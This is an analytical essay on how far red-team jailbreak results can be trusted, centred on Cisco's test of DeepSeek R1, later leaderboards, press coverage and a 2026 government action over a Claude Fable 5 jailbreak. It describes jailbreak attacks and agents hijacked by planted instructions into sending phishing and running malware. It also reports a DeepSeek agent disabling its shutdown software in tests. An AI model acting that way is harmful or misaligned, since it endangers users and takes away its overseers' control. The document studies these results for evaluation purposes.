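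None of these comparisons tests how training cost affects safety. R1 and V3 share a developer and an inexpensive base model, so if cheap training had weakened both equally, comparing them would not show it. To test the effect of cost, a developer would have to keep the training recipe fixed and vary the budget. To test the effect of reasoning training, it could train two copies of V3-Base on the same safety data, add the reasoning training to only one, and attack both with equal effort on a few hundred prompts. Without training anything new, DeepSeek could also attack the three intermediate versions of R1 it made, for which it has published only mathematics and coding scores. Attacking each in the same way would show whether R1's refusals weakened during training, and at which stage.

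## Can anyone else reproduce the result, and do other tests agree?

Outsiders can check a red-team result in three ways. They can rerun the test with the original materials, which would expose a counting error or a misjudged reply. They can repeat the procedure with newly drawn prompts, which would show whether the original prompts happened to produce an unusual result. Or they can test the same claim by a different method, with their own prompts, attacks and judge. Only the third check is likely to reveal a fault in the procedure itself, such as a biased judge, because the first two would repeat the fault.

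The table lists what each check needs, and whether Cisco's post of January 2025 supplied it.

| Item | Rerun | New prompts | Different method | In Cisco's post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 prompts | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No, only the collection's name |
| Attack code | Needed | Needed | Not needed | No |
| The models' replies | Needed to check verdicts | Not needed | Not needed | No |
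| The judge | Needed | Needed | Not needed | In outline |
| Exact model versions | Needed | Needed | Needed | Names only |
| Settings | Needed | Needed | Useful | Temperature only |
| Dates of testing | Needed for hosted models | Needed for hosted models | Useful | No |

So the post gave outsiders enough detail to try a different method, but not enough to rerun the test or repeat it properly. The missing version numbers matter because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Cisco didn't specify which one it tested. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, specified the October version when comparing R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

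One commenter under Cisco's post asked for the detailed procedure so that others could reproduce the results. Another asked how many parameters the tested R1 had. The question was sensible because DeepSeek had also released six smaller models under the R1 name.

### The promised follow-up

The further report Cisco promised did appear. In its threat roundup for February 2025, Cisco cited a research paper that "expands on" the post, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) developed an automated attack on other models and then tried it on the six in Cisco's table.

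| Model | Cisco's post | Follow-up paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 56% |

Five of the six figures are identical. Two separate draws of 50 prompts would hardly ever produce that, so the paper almost certainly reports most of the same runs as the post. Its 100% for R1 is therefore not a second confirmation. (The paper does settle the disagreement in the press over Claude's score, in favor of 36%.)

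The sixth figure, for o1-preview, more than doubled, from 26% in the post to 56% in the paper. The attack had worked almost four times as often on R1 as on o1-preview in the post, but it worked less than twice as often in the paper, where Claude replaced o1-preview as the hardest model to break. R1 still did far worse than either. But o1 was the only rival Cisco named in its written results, so the comparison that reached most readers relied on the figure that changed most. Sabbaghi and colleagues compare their 56% with a rate of 16% from earlier work, not with the 26% in the post. More attempts, a change in the model or chance could each have contributed to the rise.

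The paper also includes details missing from the post, and if both describe the same runs, some of them change what the 100% means. The 50 prompts came from HarmBench's 200 "standard" behaviors, which are bare requests, rather than from all 400 text prompts. That would explain why they covered six of HarmBench's seven categories, with copyright missing. The random sample would support conclusions only about those 200 requests. DeepSeek blamed copyright requests for R1's poor results on HarmBench, but that wouldn't explain Cisco's result, because its sample would have contained none.

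The number of attempts matters even more. The paper's standard settings allow 240 attempts at each request, so R1 could have scored 100% even if individual attempts rarely worked.

Sabbaghi and colleagues released their code when they presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025, about six months after the figure made the news. Outsiders could then repeat the procedure with new prompts.

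### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes its replies more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical ones, although Cisco said it "grants reproducibility". Computers round most decimal numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such sums for each word, and a server may change their order depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling. Usually this doesn't affect the reply. But if "Sure" and "Sorry" are almost tied as the first word, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

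Temperature 0 probably wasn't available for o1-preview, although Cisco says it sampled the target models at that setting. According to *Reasoning models*, a copy of OpenAI's developer guide from January 2025, OpenAI had fixed the temperature of its test-phase reasoning models at 1. In *Where can I get a clear schema to the parameters*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains of getting an error when trying to set it. If o1-preview ran at 1, its replies varied at random from one attempt to the next, and its score would have been the least repeatable of the six.

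DeepSeek's researchers avoided a temperature of 0 when they measured R1's abilities, partly because it made results vary considerably between versions of the model saved during training. They instead generated 4 to 64 replies to each question and averaged the scores. A red team could similarly run its whole attack several times and publish the spread of results.

A rerun may also fail to reproduce the result because the model has changed. The security company F5 publishes monthly scores for resistance to common attacks, where higher is safer. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini gained about 30 points between February and April 2026, although their names stayed the same. Grok's score rose much more, from 17.94 for Grok-3 to 89.61 for Grok 4.20, but F5 couldn't tell whether this reflected a lasting change or a rewritten system prompt that xAI might change again.

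The test can change too. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 75.78 in April and 64.33 in June. A downloaded model's parameters don't change by themselves, so the fall must have come from F5's attacks, its scoring or the way it ran the model. GPT-5.4 Nano, a hosted model, fell from 91.49 in May to 74.73 in June and returned to 91.68 in August. F5 described the June fall as the model losing ground, but the gpt-oss result suggests that the test may have become harder. To separate the two explanations, F5 could run the same unchanged open-weight model on its own computers every month, much as a laboratory checks its scales with a reference weight.

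Even old scores can be hard to check. F5's page shows the same table of scores for February and April 2026. Its May commentary gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a February score of 98.06, which would have ranked it second in that table, but the table doesn't list the model.

### Publishing an attack or keeping it secret

Publishing a working attack lets other researchers check it, but it also lets criminals use it. If the tester withholds the attack to protect the public, everyone else has to take the result on trust. But only the attack itself and the harmful replies need to be kept secret, and typical studies withhold more than that. HarmBench is public, so Cisco could have listed the 50 prompts it used, with the verdict on each for every model, without giving attackers anything new. The same goes for model versions, dates and the number of attempts.

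The harm from publication also depends on the model. The developer of a hosted model can repair it, so it makes sense to follow the usual compromise in computer security of telling the developer, waiting for a fix and then publishing. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but publishing a jailbreak for one adds less danger because anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards by other means. The hardest case is an attack like the one in the follow-up paper, which worked on models from five developers, because a tester who warns only DeepSeek leaves the other four exposed.

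Several arrangements fall between full publication and secrecy:

- A tester can give the attack to a government institute, which reruns it and publishes its own verdict. Readers still have to trust the institute, but they no longer depend on the company that made the claim.
- A third party can keep the materials and let researchers run tests on them without taking copies away. NIST has announced a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers, and its list of recent work includes a research agreement between its AI center and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data without handing it over.
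- A tester can describe the types of attack it used and publish only excerpts from examples. FAR.AI did this for its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back.
- A tester can publish counts without prompts. Cisco's later leaderboard shows how many prompts each model faced and refused, by type of attack, which is a clear improvement on the 2025 post.

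Some partial disclosures omit essential information. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and placed nine of them at medium risk. But most of the test results CAICT has reported are anonymous, so developers can't dispute such ratings and customers can't act on them.

### Did later tests bear out the R1 result?

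The best confirmation came from DeepSeek. Its researchers tested R1 with jailbreaks, using their own questions instead of HarmBench's. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts against human ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9% without the service's filter. The share for o1 rose only from 9.0% to 12.1%. DeepSeek had good reason to want a better result for R1, so this is stronger evidence than a test by a third security company would have been.

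The US government reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two main results on security:

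- Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

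TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through vendors' services. That can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their weights. CAISI therefore probably compared DeepSeek models running without a vendor's filters with American services running with whatever filters they carry. The exception is gpt-oss, which is open-weight. TechRepublic puts compliance among the American models at between 5% and 12%. If gpt-oss was within that range, filters can't explain the whole gap between the DeepSeek and American models.

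CAISI was not neutral in the contest between American and Chinese AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped the report would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. This doesn't make the 94% wrong, and DeepSeek's own figure is close to it. CAISI's choice of models for comparison deserves more suspicion. It included none from Meta, whose Llama 3.1 had failed on 48 of Cisco's 50 prompts, so its results support a claim about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but not about American models in general.

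A smaller academic comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But a safeguard in front of o3-mini rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before the model saw them. If o3-mini had answered those inputs as safely as the rest, it would have given 1.8 times as many unsafe responses, and the gap would have shrunk from tenfold to about 5.5-fold. Even that adjustment is a guess, because the blocked inputs were presumably the more blatant ones.

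Not every test found R1 unusually unsafe. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a FAR.AI study, concluded that people who can modify a model could strip the safeguards from R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku equally easily. In November 2025, F5 ranked R1 tenth on its leaderboard with a score of 72.60, almost level with gpt-oss-120b at 72.84. A month later, F5 gave Gemini 3 only about 50. F5's result conflicts with CAISI's, which found a wide gap between DeepSeek and a group of American models that included gpt-oss. The conflict remains unresolved because the two testers used different attacks and scoring, and F5 doesn't specify which version of "DeepSeek-R1" it tested.

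Based on all the evidence, Cisco was right that R1 without a filter was easy to jailbreak. It was also much easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models. There is less evidence that it was unusually easy to jailbreak compared with all its rivals.

### The same tester on other Chinese models

CAISI's later work gives no grounds for extending the R1 result to Chinese models in general. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but CAISI (2026) reported only on ability and cost, not safety. The evaluation does show that a repeat test can reach a different result when it uses different benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on a set that CAISI had committed to in advance.

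In July 2026 CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It wrote 30 malicious hacking requests, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model in the comparison, and used the results from the most effective one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, though GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

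According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit. This seems to contradict CAISI's result, but for hacking the two findings are compatible. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten practical exploit-building tasks that weren't openly malicious, the model refused none of those either. A joint British and American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work. Headlines saying that GLM-5.2 "refuses most hacking requests" or "never refuses" could therefore both be accurate, depending on the test they describe.

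CAISI's report is also a good model of disclosure. CAISI keeps the prompts private but reports their number, the kinds of activity they cover, the number of jailbreaks, and the safeguards active on each model. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers. Before testing, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two ability benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. A red team that did this could rule out a broken copy of the model as the explanation for a bad safety score.

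### Do the 2026 rankings agree?

By the summer of 2026, several organizations were ranking the same new models. F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first in its August table, with a score of 98.01, and Grok 4.5 last, with 45.20. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in July and found none for Fable 5, while it found them most cheaply for Grok 4.5.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because FAR.AI tested only four models. If it had ranked them at random, Grok would have come last and Fable in the top two one time in six. The size of the gaps is more persuasive than the order. Chance can't explain the gap FAR.AI found between the two models, and Grok 4.5 also scored 25 points below its predecessor on F5's board, so its weakness seems real. Fable 5's first place means less, since two other Claude models came within a point of it. F5 Labs (2026) also reports that it tested a revised Fable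 5, whose safety classifier Anthropic had retrained after the launch. Nobody outside Anthropic can now rerun a test on the original.

F5's second board, which covers AI agents working on multi-step tasks, ranks models differently. GPT-5.4 Mini leads it in August, and Fable 5 is not in the top ten. Claude Sonnet 5, which led in July with 98.26, is also missing in August, when the tenth-place score was 83.09. Either it lost more than 15 points in a month or F5 left it out. A model can resist one kind of attack and not another, so the second board is the more relevant one for a reader who wants an agent to handle email, but changes this large make a single month's ranking unreliable.

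Other rankings also differ. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust than DeepSeek's V4, but F5 ranked GLM-5.2 24th of 31, two places below V4 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that models' results varied with the language, the evaluation scheme, and whether the test used text or images.

Gray Swan used a very different method in November 2026, holding a contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models whose names they didn't know. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, and 2.8% of all attempts worked. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest, with 11.4%. An older Nvidia model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, had come fifth on F5's August board. These are different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they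 show that a developer's name predicts little about how its models will perform. Neither Fable 5 nor Grok 4.5 appears in the contest's headline results, so those results can't provide a third comparison of the two.

Agreement between tests is worth most when their errors are unrelated. If $n$ equally reliable tests have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, then averaging them is only as informative as averaging

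$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent ones. Three tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half. With a correlation of 1, they are worth one.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these leaderboards, but it is unlikely to be zero. F5 tests resistance to common attacks, and FAR.AI built its candidates from known techniques, some of which anyone could find on public forums. A model trained to resist well-known attacks would do well on both leaderboards, whether or not it could resist new ones. Gray Swan's contestants can invent and adapt attacks, so agreement with their results would be stronger evidence than agreement with another leaderboard built from public jailbreaks.

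Commercial interests can also push results in the same direction. Cisco and F5 both sell AI security products, and F5's boards run on its own red-teaming tool. Both benefit when models look unsafe without extra protection, so their agreement that models in general are dangerous is weaker evidence than it appears. But this incentive doesn't explain why F5 would single out Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, has no such product to sell.

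## What changes between the report and the headline?

Most people who heard that DeepSeek R1 had failed on all 50 of Cisco's prompts probably heard it from a news story. R1's 100% failure rate is the only score in the text of Cisco's post. The other five models' scores are in a chart, so a journalist had to read the chart to learn that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had failed on 48 of the 50.

### What the news kept and dropped

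Gizmodo also covered the post, in *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*, as did TechRadar, in *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. Like SecurityWeek and Dyos in Fortune, both gave the number of prompts and correctly reported that R1 blocked none of them, but the four outlets differed on the rest.

| Outlet | Named HarmBench | Mentioned the automated attack | Gave Llama's 96% | Cisco's claim about cheap training |
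|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Dyos) | No | No | No | Left out |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | Yes | Left out |
| TechRadar | Yes | Only in a quoted phrase | Yes | Left out |
| SecurityWeek | Yes | Yes | As the top of a range, without naming Llama | Kept, with its "may" |

Fortune's readers learned of one comparator, o1-preview with 26%, and so saw the widest gap in Cisco's chart and none of the narrow ones. Dyos also described the test as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, or trick questions. In fact the 50 prompts were plain harmful requests, and Cisco's software then worked out an attack on each. The mistake makes the test sound like something any bored teenager could repeat with tricks copied from a forum. (Other security companies did report that old, well-known jailbreaks worked on R1, so the impression wasn't far wrong about the model. It was wrong about this test.)

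Gizmodo wrote that the chatbot "took the bait on all 50 attempts", but there were 50 requests, and the attack may have made up to 240 attempts at each. The "F" is less clearly an error. On an American school scale, where anything under 60% fails, R1 gets an F for blocking nothing. But Llama blocked 4% of the requests, GPT-4o 14% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 36%, so they fail too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a D and o1-preview a C.

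TechRadar attributed a score of 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. The score belonged to GPT-4o, and the name looks like a blend of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The story omits Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 64%. The headline also puts "incredibly vulnerable" in quotation marks, though Cisco's post doesn't contain those words.

Smaller outlets made other mistakes. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* listed Microsoft among the companies whose models Cisco had compared with R1, but Cisco tested no Microsoft model. Wccftech credited a set of 50 tests to Adversa, a different security company. Techzine did mention Llama's poor result, but said that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have "robust" guardrails, even though Cisco's attack had worked on GPT-4o for 43 of the 50 prompts.

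Cisco itself turned the claim about cheap training from a possibility into a fact. The summary of its post hedged the claim with a "may", but further down the post says without a hedge that R1's low budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security". Tangermann quoted the unhedged sentence in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, then told Wired in an interview that TweakTown quoted that the result "tells you that there's a trade-off". Three of the four outlets in the table left out the claim, which was the weakest of Cisco's conclusions, and ITPro added a caveat of its own.

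### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco (2025) announced its AI Defense product on 15 January, 16 days before the post about R1. According to the announcement, AI Defense uses an automated red team to look for weaknesses in a customer's model, then recommends guardrails, which are also part of the product. Cisco calls Robust Intelligence, the company whose researchers tested R1, "foundational" to AI Defense. Sampath, who discussed the result with the press, was in charge of AI software products.

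Twelve days after the post, Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, told investors that AI security was "top-of-mind" for customers, especially since new AI models had emerged (*Q2FY25 Earnings Results Conference Call*, 2025). He called the growing demand for it one of the "tailwinds for Cisco". His prepared remarks didn't mention the R1 test.

None of this is evidence that Cisco miscounted. DeepSeek's own tests also found that R1 was easy to jailbreak without a filter, even though DeepSeek had the opposite interest. The post's advice to add third-party guardrails was also reasonable, since DeepSeek itself recommends a filter. In ITPro's *Cisco is jailbreaking AI models so you don’t have to worry*, Sampath argues that vendor research "feeds into making these models better".

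A commercial interest is more likely to affect what a company tests, when it publishes and how it describes the result. But it only partly explains those choices in Cisco's post. A company that sells guardrails for every model would benefit from a headline saying that every model failed, and the chart came close to supporting that claim. Cisco instead stressed the contrast between R1 and its rivals, which made a better news story because R1 was the model people were talking about.

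### Which results become news

Cisco explained in its post that it tested R1 because DeepSeek had dominated the headlines for a week and few people had discussed the model's security. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela, a threat-intelligence company, had published a "damning analysis" of DeepSeek on the Monday of that week. Adversa and a fourth company, Wallarm, also announced that they had jailbroken DeepSeek's models.

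When many companies test one famous model, the most alarming result is the most likely to be published and covered. Suppose ten companies each run 50 prompts against a model whose true attack success rate is 50%. By chance alone, the highest of the ten results will be about 61% on average. If that result gets the headline, readers will see a figure about 11 points too high, even though nobody did anything wrong. In practice the companies would also use different attacks and judges, so the highest result could be much further from the average. Chance can't explain R1's score, however, because a model with a true rate of 50% would almost never fail on all 50 prompts.

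Selection also affects which model gets attention. Llama 3.1 405B failed almost as badly as R1 in the same test and was also free to download, but it appears in none of the headlines quoted here. It was six months old by January 2025, and another weak result for it would have surprised few editors.

Headlines also tend to use the most extreme number from a study. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) covers a newer Cisco test in which researchers got biological-weapons information out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The headline continues "Attack success rates hit 88%", the top of the range.

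This selection can be strong in medical research. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) traced press coverage of 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor to a disease, and of the 306 meta-analyses that later pooled them. Newspapers covered 156 of the studies (3.3%) and five of the meta-analyses (1.6%). Studies in more prominent journals got more coverage.

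Corrections get even less attention. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) traced later research, up to 2011, on the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers had covered most in the 1990s. According to *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, later work refuted or greatly weakened most of the findings, and newspapers almost never told their readers. The Fortune story still gives o1-preview's original 26%, not the 56% in Cisco's follow-up paper.

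### Where exaggeration enters

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested whether journalists deserve the blame they usually get for exaggerated science news. They collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal paper behind each one, and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported only that people who drink wine are more likely to have a certain disease, a statement in the press release that wine causes the disease would be exaggerated.

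*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The last two columns give the share of news stories that exaggerated, split by whether the press release did.

| Kind of exaggeration | Sample | Press releases that exaggerated | News, if the release did | News, if it didn't |
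|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Both studies found that news stories were far more likely to overstate a causal link, or to apply an animal result to people, when the press release had already done so. Bratton and colleagues did not replicate the earlier result for exaggerated advice. They suspect this is because of how exaggerated advice was defined, since the definition would include a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate if the paper hadn't given one.

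Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally help draft these press releases and approve them. It is unclear whether exaggerating brings more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

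These studies can't prove that the press release caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists might independently overstate a tempting result. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent in 312 press releases before publication. For a random selection, the researchers suggested changes that the press offices could refuse: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both.

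The researchers' suggestions to press offices had small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they hadn't. A caveat about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant. But many press offices had already started writing more cautiously on their own, so the two groups differed little. When Adams and colleagues looked at what the press releases contained, 20% of news stories included a caveat if the release had one, and under 1% did if it didn't. That comparison is no longer randomised, but the gap is large and easily explained, since journalists rarely add a caveat that nobody has given them. Cautious press releases got about as much coverage as the rest.

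### From university press releases to company blogs

The percentages from health news don't apply to Cisco's post. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration because every press release was based on a peer-reviewed paper. Cisco's post was both the study and the press release, and the follow-up paper came later. A journalist could check the claim that R1 "contrasts starkly" with other leading models only against the chart in the same post.

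Research on drug companies is closer in one respect, since they also have something to sell. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* (Kuriya, Schneid and Bell, 2008) examined 235 press releases from the ten top-selling companies and found that 21% weren't explicit about where the original data came from. But a drug company is usually promoting its own product and gains by reassuring people, whereas a security company testing somebody else's model gains by worrying them.

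Journalists probably reuse the source's wording when covering red-team studies too. Fortune, TechRadar, ITPro and Tangermann all repeated Cisco's phrase that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Cisco's post has no limitations section, as a reader pointed out in the comments, so journalists had little caution to pass on. ITPro added a caveat about the training claim, the kind of addition that Adams and colleagues found to be very rare.

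Journalists can keep the caveats when a tester supplies them. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, published 34 evaluations of an AI agent running on a new DeepSeek model. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but it did so in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) gives both figures. It also reports when the tests took place, that DeepSeek provided no funding, and that Fangcun warned the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. But the headline mentions only the "safety gaps", while the article's first sentence starts by saying that the model's safety controls were stronger than in earlier versions.

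### The case for fast coverage

A quick and slightly wrong story can still do some good. In the last week of January 2025, companies were downloading R1 and building products on it. They needed to know that its refusals were weak and that they should add a filter, and they could learn roughly that even from Gizmodo's "F". If the press had waited for Sabbaghi and colleagues to present their paper at a conference in July, the warning would have come about six months later.

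Coverage may also push developers to fix faults, though this is harder to show. SecurityWeek reported that DeepSeek closed a separate leak of its chatbot's standing instructions after being notified, so the notification alone may have prompted the fix. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside evaluation of one of its models, published in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. Bad headlines might have encouraged DeepSeek to commission the evaluation, but so might customers, regulators or its own researchers.

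The evidence from universities is slightly better. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational research overstated their findings in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after work by Sumner and colleagues had received wide publicity. The paper acknowledges that the drop may have had other causes, but it is what one would expect if public criticism works.

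The need for speed doesn't excuse leaving out Llama's score, which was in the chart on the day Cisco published and would have taken one sentence to mention. Leaving out the weaker rivals could also lead readers to a bad decision. A company that believed Techzine's account of "robust" guardrails and replaced R1 with GPT-4o would have gotten a model that failed on 86% of the same prompts.

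## What happened when a government acted on one jailbreak report?

In June 2026 the US government acted on a report of one jailbreak, and Anthropic took its most capable public model offline for more than two weeks. The evidence at issue was a demonstration that the model's safeguards could fail, not an attack success rate. Officials decided within about a day what it meant for national security.

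The model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on Tuesday 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added separate classifiers to detect risky requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If those safeguards failed badly enough, anyone with an account could use Mythos's hacking abilities.

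### From launch to shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week, and its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

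The government did some checking before it acted. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official says that the National Security Agency (NSA) looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* makes the stronger claim that the NSA concluded users could strip the guardrails away. The NSA could have confirmed that Amazon's bypass worked without learning how much of Mythos it unlocked.

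An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the talks had begun hours earlier. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

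Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realized that the models would have to come down, and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government then "reluctantly" issued the order. He also pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon must be serious. He used Anthropic's own words fairly, but he assumed that the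 bypass gave people Mythos's dangerous abilities, which was the point in dispute.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday. It said the jailbreak was narrow and the demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find without any bypass. It added that the US government, the UK government's AISI, private organizations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

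The thousands of hours of testing are weaker support than they sound. Even if a search finds no universal jailbreak, many narrow ones may still exist, and Anthropic says it warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. So the earlier testing and Amazon's finding were compatible.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company first said that this wasn't a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic says it never refused to resolve the problem. These accounts could both be roughly true if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model that afternoon but was willing to work on the flaw. Anthropic's side has also given two accounts of the government's permission. In one Axios story, it says the company had explicit approval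 to release Fable. In another, it says the company told the government of its plans several times and heard no objection.

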